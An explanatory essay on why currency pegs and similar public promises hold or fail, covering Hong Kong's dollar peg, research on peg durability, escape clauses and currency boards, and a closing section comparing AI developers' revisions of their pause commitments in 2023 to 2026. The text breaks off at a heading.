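In early May 2025 large amounts of money flowed into Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong dollar rose to 7.75 per US dollar, the strong limit of its trading band. It hit that limit four times on three trading days, according to the HKMA's *Recent dynamics in the Hong Kong dollar market* (2025). The HKMA sold HK$129.4 billion to meet the demand, which left banks with far more cash than they needed, and interbank rates fell sharply.

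Borrowing Hong Kong dollars to buy US dollars, which economists call a carry trade, then became very attractive. A trader who borrowed HK$775 million at 7.75 could buy US$100 million. While the peg held, the exchange rate could not move against this trader, and if it later reached 7.85, repaying the loan would take only US$98.7 million. In late June, three-month Hong Kong bills also yielded 3.7 percentage points less than US Treasury bills, which would add about US$0.9 million to the profit over three months.

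So many people did this that within weeks the currency had fallen to the other limit. Between 25 June and 13 August it hit 7.85 twelve times, and the HKMA bought HK$119.95 billion. The Exchange Fund Advisory Committee's *Report on Currency Board Operations* gives the figures for that summer and autumn:

| | 23 June 2025 | 8 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' clearing balances (HK$ billion) | 173.5 | 54.2 |
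| Notes and coins (HK$ billion) | 626 | 641 |
| HKMA bills and notes (HK$ billion) | 1,324 | 1,325 |
| Monetary base (HK$ billion) | 2,123 | 2,021 |
| One-month interbank rate | about 0.7% | 3.5% |

The adjustment worked, though not smoothly. By 15 July the HKMA had made nearly three-quarters of its purchases, but interbank rates rose only in mid-August, once the banks' spare cash was mostly gone. The currency then recovered to 7.78, helped by mainland investors buying Hong Kong shares. The average rate on new mortgages rose from 2.10% in June to 3.31% in August, which adds about HK$48,000 a year in interest on a loan of HK$4 million.

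When a currency board sells US dollars, the remaining dollars tend to cover a larger share of the monetary base. If a board has 110 dollars behind 100 units and spends 10 dollars buying back 10 units, it has 100 dollars behind 90 units, and its backing rises from 110% to 111%. On 6 August 2025, in the middle of the outflow, Hong Kong's backing reached 112.5%, the level at which the HKMA must move the surplus into its longer-term investments.

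In its annual report the HKMA called 2025 a "powerful testimony" to the system's resilience. The year was good evidence that the mechanism works but a weak test of the government's resolve, because the people selling Hong Kong dollars were not expecting a devaluation and most of them were relying on the peg to hold. In October 2025 the market price for US dollars to be delivered a year later was about HK$7.73, which is stronger for the Hong Kong dollar than the peg's upper limit. Investors also accepted much less interest on Hong Kong dollars than they could have earned in US dollars, whereas in 1998 they had demanded extra interest for holding the currency.

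According to the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee's *Report on Currency Board Operations* for early 2026, the currency touched neither limit between mid-August 2025 and late April 2026, and clearing balances stayed at about HK$54 billion. But Hong Kong interest rates slipped below US rates again. By late June the currency was approaching 7.85, and a slump in local shares had reduced demand for cash, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong dollar nears weak end on low volatility, cheap rates* (2026).

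On 16 September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years. The HKMA raised its base rate to 4.25% the next day, but the large banks left their lending and savings rates unchanged (The Business Times, *Hong Kong Monetary Authority raises rate for first time in three years*, 2026). Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, expected the wider gap between Hong Kong and US interest rates to push the currency towards its weak limit of 7.85 per US dollar. By early October it was trading at about 7.847, and Yue said that sales at the limit were possible but that their timing was hard to predict (now財經, *金管局丨余偉文:港滙偏軟主要反映兩大因素影響*). The currency was still close to the limit on 1 December (METROHK, *港元續近弱方，日圓轉強，歐英澳幣齊走弱*, 2026).

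A carry trade is less attractive at that level because someone who sells Hong Kong dollars at 7.847 can gain almost nothing more from the exchange rate and would lose about 1.2% if it went back to 7.75. Recovering that loss would take more than a year of interest at the April 2026 gap of 1.15 percentage points on one-month loans. *Inside the LERS* (2026), by AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, links the past decade's larger swings within the band to US monetary policy, capital flows and the amount of cash in the market.

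### Which explanations the case supports

The most common explanation for the peg's survival is the size of Hong Kong's reserves. Large reserves meant that nothing forced Hong Kong off its peg in 1998, but they do not explain why the government was willing to accept the deflation that followed. The reserves stood at US$440.5 billion at the end of October 2026, more than five times the currency in circulation, according to 金融界's *香港金管局：10月底香港官方外汇储备资产增至4405亿美元* (2026). They equalled only about 36% of the Hong Kong dollar money supply, which includes bank deposits, compared with 22% in the small currency board described earlier.

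Sound public finances explain more of that. The government entered the crisis with almost no debt and about HK$458 billion in savings. It then ran deficits in five of the next six financial years, and by March 2004 its savings had fallen to HK$275 billion. Unlike Argentina's government, it could spend its savings to get through the recession. It also had little to gain from devaluing to shrink its debts, the temptation in Obstfeld's first model.

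The banks withstood the fall in property prices because rules had generally limited mortgages to 70% of a home's value and because most borrowers kept paying. At the worst point, in 2001, only about 1.4% of mortgages were more than three months overdue. Hong Kong therefore avoided a bank run like Argentina's, though strong banks alone would not have been enough, since Argentina's banks had also looked strong in 1998.

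The peg seems to have survived because wages and prices were flexible enough for the adjustment to end before voters or politicians lost patience. Prices fell faster than in Argentina, but wages were less flexible than the peg's supporters often imply, since unemployment roughly quadrupled. The political system may also have helped, because Hong Kong's leader, unlike British and Argentine ministers, did not face a general election.

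The order of events suggests that fixed rules were not the reason the peg survived its worst attack. The rules in 1998 were looser than today's, the government departed even from those, and the tighter ones came a week after it stopped buying shares. The tighter rules may well explain why later pressure has been so mild, but so might the defence itself, as Drazen's model would suggest.

The law explains little of the peg's survival. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document since 1997, requires full reserve backing for the currency but does not mention an exchange rate. The government could change the rate without new legislation. Argentina lost its peg even though it had set the rate in a statute.

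China's support is the hardest explanation to assess. In March 1998 Zhu Rongji, the new Chinese premier, promised to protect Hong Kong at any cost, and China kept its own currency stable through the crisis. Hong Kong never had to draw on mainland reserves, but the possibility that it could may have deterred speculators. The peg had lasted 14 years under British rule, through the stock market crash of 1987, the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and a brief attack after Mexico's devaluation in 1995. It therefore did not need mainland backing to survive those earlier shocks, though they were milder than the one in 1998.

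Hong Kong had reserves, savings, solid banks and Chinese support in August 1998, so its survival alone is not enough to tell which of them it could have done without. Comparing it with Argentina narrows the list a little, because Argentina had well-regulated banks and a strict law. But Argentina lacked both public savings and a powerful backer, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of those two.

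### The case for changing the peg

The main argument for a change is that Hong Kong takes its interest rates from the United States while its economy depends increasingly on mainland China. In the decade after 2008, near-zero US rates helped push home prices to some of the highest in the world. When the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, Hong Kong had to follow while its property market was falling and China's economy was slowing. The rate increase of September 2026 was a response to American inflation.

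Joseph Yam, who ran the HKMA during the 1998 attack, argued in 2012 that Hong Kong should consider alternatives, including a wider band or a link to another currency. The government said it had no intention of changing the system. Officials would have to say this even if they were preparing a change, so such statements are weak evidence of what they think.

Each alternative has a drawback. A float would let Hong Kong set its own interest rate, but the exchange rate of a small financial centre could swing widely. A basket of currencies, as in Singapore, would spread the risk, but the public could not check it as easily, and a large part of the peg's appeal in 1983 was that people could quickly check it. A link to the renminbi would suit Hong Kong's trade better, but China still restricts money moving across its borders, so a currency board could not be sure of exchanging renminbi reserves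 freely in a crisis.

Relying on the US dollar also carries a political risk. In 2020 American officials reportedly discussed limiting Hong Kong banks' access to dollars to punish China for its new security law, but then dropped the idea. The HKMA's large reserves would be of little use if it could not spend them.

Investors have repeatedly bet that the currency would leave its band, which has not moved since 2005. The fund manager Bill Ackman bet in 2011 that it would rise above the band and in 2022 that it would fall below it, and another, Kyle Bass, bet on a collapse in 2019. At the end of October 2026 the HKMA held HK$2,351 billion against a monetary base of HK$2,095 billion, according to 金融界's *香港金管局：截至10末外汇基金总资产为43293亿港元 环比增加209亿港元* (2026). It could therefore still buy back the entire base at 7.85.

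## How long pegs last and how they end

Most pegs last only a few years, but a country that has already kept one for several years will probably keep it for another year. Hong Kong's peg is unusual in having lasted 43 years. Many pegs end in a devaluation, after which the government pegs again at a new rate. Argentina's was unusual in ending in riots and a default.

### Why the counts disagree

In *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), Obstfeld and Rogoff looked for currencies that had stayed within about 2% of a fixed rate for at least five years. They found that, apart from small tourist economies, oil states and tiny principalities, "literally only a handful of countries" qualified. Thailand was among them, and its peg collapsed in 1997.

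Michael Klein and Nancy Marion (1997) studied pegs in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1957 to 1991, treating a devaluation as the end of a peg. The typical peg lasted about ten months, though a few lasted for many years.

*The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes* (Klein and Shambaugh, 2006), a larger study, gave a more hopeful picture. It covered 125 countries from 1973 to 2004, excluding those with fewer than 400,000 people. Klein and Shambaugh counted a currency as pegged in a calendar year if every month-end rate was within 2% of a single central rate. A devaluation ended one peg and, if the new rate held, began another.

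They found 398 pegs, which lasted a median of two years and an average of 4.7. About 44% lasted a single year, and 30% lasted at least five. But of the countries with a peg in any given year, 82% still had it a year later and 55% kept it for at least five more years.

Both sets of figures come from the same data. Suppose ten countries each peg for one year and an eleventh pegs for 20. Ten of the eleven pegs fail within a year, but the long one accounts for 20 of the 30 years of pegging. A list of every peg will therefore show mostly failures, even though an exporter who signs a contract in a pegged currency is more likely to be dealing with a long-lasting one.

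The count also depends on its date. Obstfeld and Rogoff were writing just after crises in Europe and Mexico and a large devaluation in Africa. By Klein and Shambaugh's measure, an average of 17 countries had pegs at least five years old between 1994 and 1998, but 36 did in 2000. Thirteen of those 36 use the CFA franc, a shared African currency pegged to the French franc and later to the euro. They devalued together in January 1994, which removed them all from the list until the new peg was five years old. The 36 also included Argentina, whose peg collapsed a little over a year later.

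Newer data separate devaluations from departures from a peg. Bleaney and Tian (2017), in *Are Fixed Exchange Rates Still a Mirage?*, measured how closely each currency followed a major one in each year from 1980 to 2016 and tested for a single jump in the rate. They then classified each year as a fixed rate, a float, or a parity change, in which the government moved the official rate, almost always downwards, but kept a peg.

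Take a currency that holds for five years, loses 15% in the sixth and then holds for six more. The main methods describe it differently:

| Method | What it records |
|---|---|
| Klein and Shambaugh | Two pegs, of five and six years, with a one-year float between them |
| Bleaney and Tian | Eleven fixed years and one parity change |
| Classifications that allow devaluations within a peg | One peg of 12 years |

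Anyone holding the currency in the sixth year lost 15%, so the first description is better for asking whether the promise was kept, and the last for asking whether governments have given up pegging. *Exchange Arrangements Entering the 21st Century* (Ilzetzki, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2017) examined 194 countries and territories from 1946 to 2016. It concluded that economists had overstated the shift to floating, and that most arrangements still allowed only limited exchange rate movement.

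Klein and Shambaugh found that about half of floats lasted less than three years, and took this as a sign that broken pegs tend to re-form. Bleaney and Tian object that many of these short floats were only devaluations. Their own figures partly support this. Of the countries that changed their parity in 1980–99, 35% had a fixed rate the following year, but 56% had left the peg and were floating.

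### Pegs last longer when inflation is low

Fixed rates became more durable after 2000. The percentages below, calculated from Bleaney and Tian's counts, show what happened to a fixed rate one year later.

| One year later | 1980–99 | 2000–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Still fixed | 84.4% | 90.8% |
| Parity changed | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| Floating | 5.2% | 5.0% |

If those odds applied every year, a fixed rate would last about six years on average in the first period and eleven in the second. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer devaluations.

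Bleaney and Tian attribute it mainly to lower inflation, since the gap then widens more slowly. In their estimates, each extra percentage point of inflation, up to about 22%, raised the chance of a parity change the following year by 0.4 percentage points. The risk was therefore about three percentage points higher for a country with 10% inflation than for one with 2%. Countries more open to foreign capital had no higher risk, which counts against Obstfeld and Rogoff's view that global capital markets were making pegs untenable.

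The model explains only a small part of why some countries devalued and others did not, and part of the decline remained even after controlling for inflation. The data also stop in 2016, before inflation rose again in much of the world in 2021 and 2022.

Older pegs are less likely to break than new ones, on average. In Klein and Shambaugh's data, 56% of pegs survived into a second year, and 71% of those survived into a third. After three years, the chance of lasting another year was above 85%. One explanation is that people come to trust a peg as it ages. Another is that weak pegs fail early, so the pegs that remain are stronger.

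The second explanation alone can account for the pattern. Suppose half of all new pegs are fragile, with a 60% chance of ending each year, and half are solid, with a 5% chance. Then 33% of the pegs end in the first year, 21% of the remaining pegs end in the second, and 13% of those left end in the third. The failure rate falls by more than half even though each peg's risk of ending stays the same.

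Bleaney and Tian's results lean towards this second explanation. Across countries, each extra year of a fixed rate, up to ten, was associated with a risk of parity change about one percentage point lower, but the effect disappeared when they compared each country only with its own past. However, the comparison within countries has to exclude those that never changed their parity, where trust may have grown most. So a long record is a good reason to expect a peg to last, but it may reflect the characteristics of the country more than the benefits of keeping a promise for a long time.

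### Currency boards as a group

Currency boards had an excellent record until 2001. Ghosh, Gulde and Wolf (2000), in *Currency boards*, found few speculative attacks on them and almost no forced exits. Countries that gave up their boards did so mainly for political reasons, and the change was usually uneventful.

Most of those boards were colonial. A colony's board typically held its reserves in the ruling power's currency, and no local government could devalue to win an election. When colonies became independent, many replaced their boards with central banks as a mark of sovereignty. The record of these boards is weak evidence of what an elected government will do when unemployment is 15%.

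Modern boards are a better test, but the governments that choose them may have been ready to stop printing money anyway. Countries also tend to adopt boards after a disaster. Ghosh and colleagues found faster growth under boards than under floats or ordinary pegs, but warned that this growth might be a rebound from a very low starting point.

Researchers have split the lower inflation under currency boards into a discipline effect, because boards create less money, and a credibility effect, because people become more willing to hold it. The credibility effect is harder to attribute to a government's prior intentions because it depends on what the public believes, though the public might also have believed a determined government without a board. Ghosh (1998), in *Currency Boards*, found that boards still had lower inflation after a statistical adjustment for countries' choice of system. That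 adjustment can account only for differences economists can measure, and a government's resolve is hard to measure.

Even after Argentina's board collapsed, Wolf, Ghosh and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Currency Boards in Retrospect and Prospect* that boards reduce inflation significantly and do not seem to slow growth or make countries much more prone to crises. Their case studies were Argentina, Estonia, Lithuania, Bulgaria, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. One collapse among five boards is too little evidence to estimate how often boards fail, and the other four boards were all in small European economies that hoped to join the European Union.

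### Suspending a promise without breaking it

A government can suspend a peg without breaking its promise if it does so under an escape clause that people knew about in advance, but not for a reason it comes up with on the day it leaves, however good. Britain said in September 1992 that it was suspending its ERM membership, but the rules had no clause for recessions and Britain never rejoined.

The best-known escape clause was an unwritten one in the gold standard, under which a government fixed the price of gold in its currency and exchanged its money for gold at that price. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that people understood this as a conditional promise. In a major war, the government could stop paying in gold and print money to finance the fighting. After the war and a period of adjustment, it would resume payment at the old price.

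Britain suspended gold payments in 1797, when its reserves were depleted and France was threatening to invade, and resumed them in 1821. It suspended them again from 1914 to 1925. The United States suspended payments in 1862, during the Civil War, and resumed them in 1879 at the prewar price of $20.67 an ounce. In each case the government had to bring down prices that had risen during the war, which hurt farmers, manufacturers and anyone in debt.

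The return at the old price made the clause valuable. Suppose a wartime paper dollar is worth 70 cents in gold. Someone who lends the government 100 paper dollars gives up $70 worth of gold, and will receive $100 worth if the government goes back to the old price before repaying. If the government sets a lower value for its currency, the lender may get back only $70 worth. A government can therefore borrow more cheaply when it most needs the money if lenders trust it to return to the old price.

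American investors expected a return to gold. Bordo and Kydland report calculations by the economist Charles Calomiris, who compared government bonds payable in paper dollars with others payable in gold from 1869 to 1878. The paper bonds paid less interest, so investors must have expected paper dollars to gain value. In most half-years, their forecasts were close to the actual change in value. One of the two large errors came in early 1876, before an election in which the return to gold was at stake.

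Even this clause was vague about how long the adjustment might last. The war with France ended in 1815, but the Bank of England repeatedly asked for more time. Bordo and Kydland treat those postponements as departures from the rule, but Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, count the whole suspension until 1821 as a proper use of the clause. Michael Bordo co-wrote both papers, so even 170 years later it was hard to tell a long suspension from a broken promise.

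Bordo and Schwartz traced the record of 21 countries. Britain, France, Germany and the United States all kept to the gold standard's rule from 1880 until the First World War, but many poorer countries did not. Argentina began converting its currency into gold in 1867, 1883, 1899 and 1927, and stopped each time. The 1899 attempt used a form of currency board and lasted until war broke out in 1914. Loose budgets were often to blame, but Bordo and Schwartz acknowledge that countries living off a few exports such as coffee or nitrate also suffered larger shocks. The rule may therefore have been easier for richer countries to keep.

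The clause that let governments suspend gold payments stopped working once people doubted that payments would resume at the old rate. After the First World War, France and Germany returned to gold only after devaluing. Governments in the 1920s and 1930s could no longer suspend payments safely, because investors who feared another devaluation would have moved their money out.

### How a loose clause invites attacks

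Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange Rate Escape Clauses* examines a government that decides for itself when conditions are bad enough to devalue, and suffers political damage each time it does. Its decision depends partly on wages, which in turn depend on whether workers expect it to devalue.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the danger. Unemployment is 8% in a normal year and 14% in a slump, which comes one year in five. The government will devalue by 10% whenever unemployment passes 10%. Workers agree their wages before they know whether there will be a slump, and they ask for an extra 1% for every 1% of devaluation they expect. Each extra 1% on wages raises unemployment by half a percentage point, and each 1% of devaluation lowers it by the same amount.

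Workers' expectations of devaluation can be self-fulfilling. If workers expect a devaluation only in slumps, they expect an average devaluation of 2%, and unemployment in a normal year rises to 9%. That is below the level at which the government devalues, so it devalues only in slumps. If workers expect a devaluation every year, they ask for 10% more pay. Unemployment would then reach 13% even in a normal year, so the government devalues every year.

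| | Unemployment in a normal year | Unemployment in a slump | Devaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable peg | 8% | 14% | never |
| Clause that people expect only in slumps | 9% | 10% | one year in five |
| Clause that people expect every year | 8% | 14% | every year |

In the second row the clause works as intended, making slumps much milder in exchange for slightly higher unemployment in normal years. In the third, the country has the same unemployment as under an irrevocable peg, plus a 10% devaluation every year and the political damage that comes with it. Obstfeld notes that a switch from one set of expectations to the other may look like a sudden speculative attack.

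The clause in this example fails even though anyone could check the unemployment figure, because fear of a devaluation pushes unemployment over the limit. Suppose instead that the government could devalue only after a fall in foreign demand, as measured by other countries' statistics. If it kept to that condition, the workers' fears could not cause a devaluation, and the third row would disappear.

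A major war met this standard fairly well because everybody could see it and governments seldom start wars to avoid paying in gold. Bordo and Schwartz argue that the rule also had to be simple, with few exceptions, so that a government could not pass off a convenient decision as a response to an emergency. A financial crisis is a worse trigger because the government's own policies may have caused it.

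The Bretton Woods system, which governed most Western exchange rates from 1945 to 1971, had a much looser clause. It let a country change its rate in a "fundamental disequilibrium", but the agreement never defined the term. Speculators who saw a country's trade deficit growing could guess that its government would soon invoke the clause. According to Bordo and Schwartz, speculative attacks accompanied changes in exchange rates and became more serious as capital controls weakened.

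An escape clause works only if outsiders can verify its trigger and the promiser does not control that trigger, either directly or through the fears that the clause itself creates. The clause also needs a deadline or a test for resuming the promise, which even the gold standard left vague.

### Ending a currency board by joining the euro

Three countries have ended currency boards without a devaluation or a crisis by adopting the currency to which they had pegged.

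| | Board began | Euro adopted | Years with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | June 1992 | January 2011 | 18½ |
| Lithuania | April 1994 | January 2015 | almost 21 |
| Bulgaria | July 1997 | January 2026 | 28½ |

Estonia, like Bulgaria, never changed its original rate. Lithuania first pegged its currency to the dollar, then switched to the euro in 2002 at that day's market rate. All three countries exchanged their currencies for euros at the rate their boards had defended, so people who held the national currency until the last day lost nothing.

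The backward reasoning that destroys a doomed peg does not lead to a run if investors are sure that the peg will end at the existing rate. They have no reason to sell on the last day, and so no need to sell earlier.

The prospect of joining the euro also gave governments more to lose by abandoning a peg. A country must normally spend two years in the current version of the Exchange Rate Mechanism without devaluing before it can join. A devaluation would have restarted the two-year period and cast doubt on the whole application. In 2009 output fell by roughly a seventh in both Estonia and Lithuania, more than it fell in Argentina in any year before its peg collapsed. Both governments cut spending and public wages instead of devaluing. Estonia kept its budget deficit within the limit for entry, and in 2010 the European Union approved its application.

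A country that plans to end its peg by joining the euro may not control when it joins. The EU turned Lithuania down in 2006 because its inflation was about a tenth of a percentage point over the limit, and the country had to wait almost nine more years. The peg survived the delay, so the prospect of early entry cannot have been the only thing sustaining it. Estonia and Lithuania also had low public debt at the start of the crisis, and the Nordic banks that owned most of their banking systems kept financing their subsidiaries. Joining the euro gave none of these countries an interest rate of its own. They ended their pegs by making a stronger commitment, which does not help a country that needs a weaker currency.

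### Leaving in good times

Economists usually advise countries that want a more flexible exchange rate to leave a peg while it is under no pressure. In *Exit Strategies*, Eichengreen, Ötker and colleagues (1998) argued that many developing countries would benefit from more flexibility as capital became more mobile. They advised governments to make the change while money was flowing in and the currency was strong. A currency floated then is likely to rise or barely move, so the change does not ruin people with foreign debts or frighten depositors.

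Governments seldom leave a peg while it is under no pressure, because keeping it is then much easier than breaking it. By the time the pegged rate is far enough from the currency's underlying value to justify leaving, speculators can see the gap too.

Leaving a peg early insures a country against a forced exit, but the minister who makes the decision may not be in office to benefit. Suppose an orderly exit today would cost 50, a forced exit during a crisis would cost 400, and the chance of such a crisis is 5% each year. Over ten years, the chance of a crisis is 40% and the expected cost of waiting is about 160, so the country should leave now. For a minister who expects to be gone in two years, the chance is just under 10% and the expected cost is 39, which is less than the 50 for leaving now, so it makes sense to wait. Elections add to the temptation to wait. In Latin America between 1960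 and 1999, governments were more likely to keep a peg as an election approached.

Preparing to leave a peg is also difficult. Before a country floats its currency, its banks and firms need to be able to manage currency risk, but they have little reason to learn while they trust the peg. If the government tells them to start, investors may conclude that it is about to abandon the peg. Fear of this reaction kept Argentina's officials from discouraging dollar loans.

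Poland avoided part of this problem by leaving its peg in small steps. During the 1990s it let the zloty's official rate slide at an announced pace and repeatedly widened the band around it. Banks and firms grew used to a moving exchange rate, and the authorities never had to defend a single price that everyone expected them to abandon. By the time Poland floated the zloty in April 2000, it could already move 15% to either side of its official rate.

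## AI developers' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

AI developers also make public promises that can become expensive to keep. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. It withdrew this promise in February 2026. That November it delayed training its next model anyway. By then its rival OpenAI had paused its own training twice. No published promise clearly required any of these pauses.

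### Anthropic's original promise

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help someone build a biological weapon, the policy called for stricter safeguards. These included filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers from training that a thief could use to run the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

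In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies might copy it. It also hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would help persuade rivals and governments to act, and that governments would be helping to provide the hardest safeguards by the time they were due. Anthropic described the early levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail but left the later levels, which covered the most dangerous models, largely undefined.

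Anthropic's promise also had an escape clause, in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research blog post by Williams and Freund for the AI policy group GovAI, traces how the clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would publicly acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government for regulation.

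Other revisions loosened the rules that could trigger a pause. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists them:

- In October 2024 the company moved from full testing every three months to every six. If a model could copy itself and survive on its own, this would now lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it had built models at the level below.
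- In May 2025, the month in which it first applied ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. For instance, it said that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In October 2024, it also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

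Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that language and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

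The commitments that Anthropic kept regardless of what its rivals did were more modest. It would maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it would also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models were and why it thought the benefits justified going ahead. If that argument relied heavily on the risk that rivals were creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, would have to approve the report. A report needed outside review only if it covered a "highly capable" model and its public version left out important information.

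What remains of the pause promise is in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models, or close to having them, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
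| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under the appendix, Anthropic has to delay only if it is well ahead or if all its serious rivals are demonstrably careful, so it need not delay if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic also concedes there that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

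### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest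 safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

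Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company therefore had a reason not to declare it, and failing to do so could have misled the public about the risk.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later saw it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

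They still saw a loss in the change, because releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pause promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A company that reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release anyway will not draw the same response. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own safety goals and mostly judges its own progress, and they thought it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work.

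Mowshowitz was harsher. He credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but said it had broken commitments that people had relied on. As evidence he quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Hubinger responded that he had only called the conditions clear and had never said they would not change.

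The two assessments differ most over the escape clause. Williams and Freund took it to mean that every commitment had been conditional in principle. Mowshowitz replied in effect that the clause was written for emergencies, in which a rival had already crossed a threshold and Anthropic would add little to the risk by following. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, even if doing so adds a good deal to the risk.

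The wording supports Mowshowitz, and Williams and Freund describe the same shift. The old policy required strict safeguards by default and allowed exceptions, whereas the new one starts with looser safeguards and tightens them only under certain conditions. The policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic broke no rule by changing it. But Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, as Williams and Freund also accept.

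### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that the company might pause even where the appendix did not require it. In version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which commits it to nothing specific. The company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists 3.4 as the current version (Anthropic, 2026).

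The revisions also redefined the threshold for automated research, which decides whether a model counts as highly capable. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two normal years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as powerful in a year, they would have to make it 81 times as powerful. Version 3.4 specifies that AI tools do not count if they merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

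Within months Anthropic decided that it had reached this threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met the policy's threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. Reaching such a threshold could have led to a pause under the 2023 promise, but under the current policy it does so only in the situations listed in the appendix.

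### How OpenAI and Google qualified their promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

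In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. By November it required evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It is unclear whether the clause about rivals is still in the rules.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less specific from the start. Under the first version, published in May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, Google would put further development or release on hold, or take other measures. The February 2025 version presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

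These clauses differ in what a rival has to do before a developer can loosen its promise. OpenAI's applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's 2024 clause also applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold, and Google's doesn't specify an event.

### The September statements and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four competing AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began with an essay. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", meaning the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

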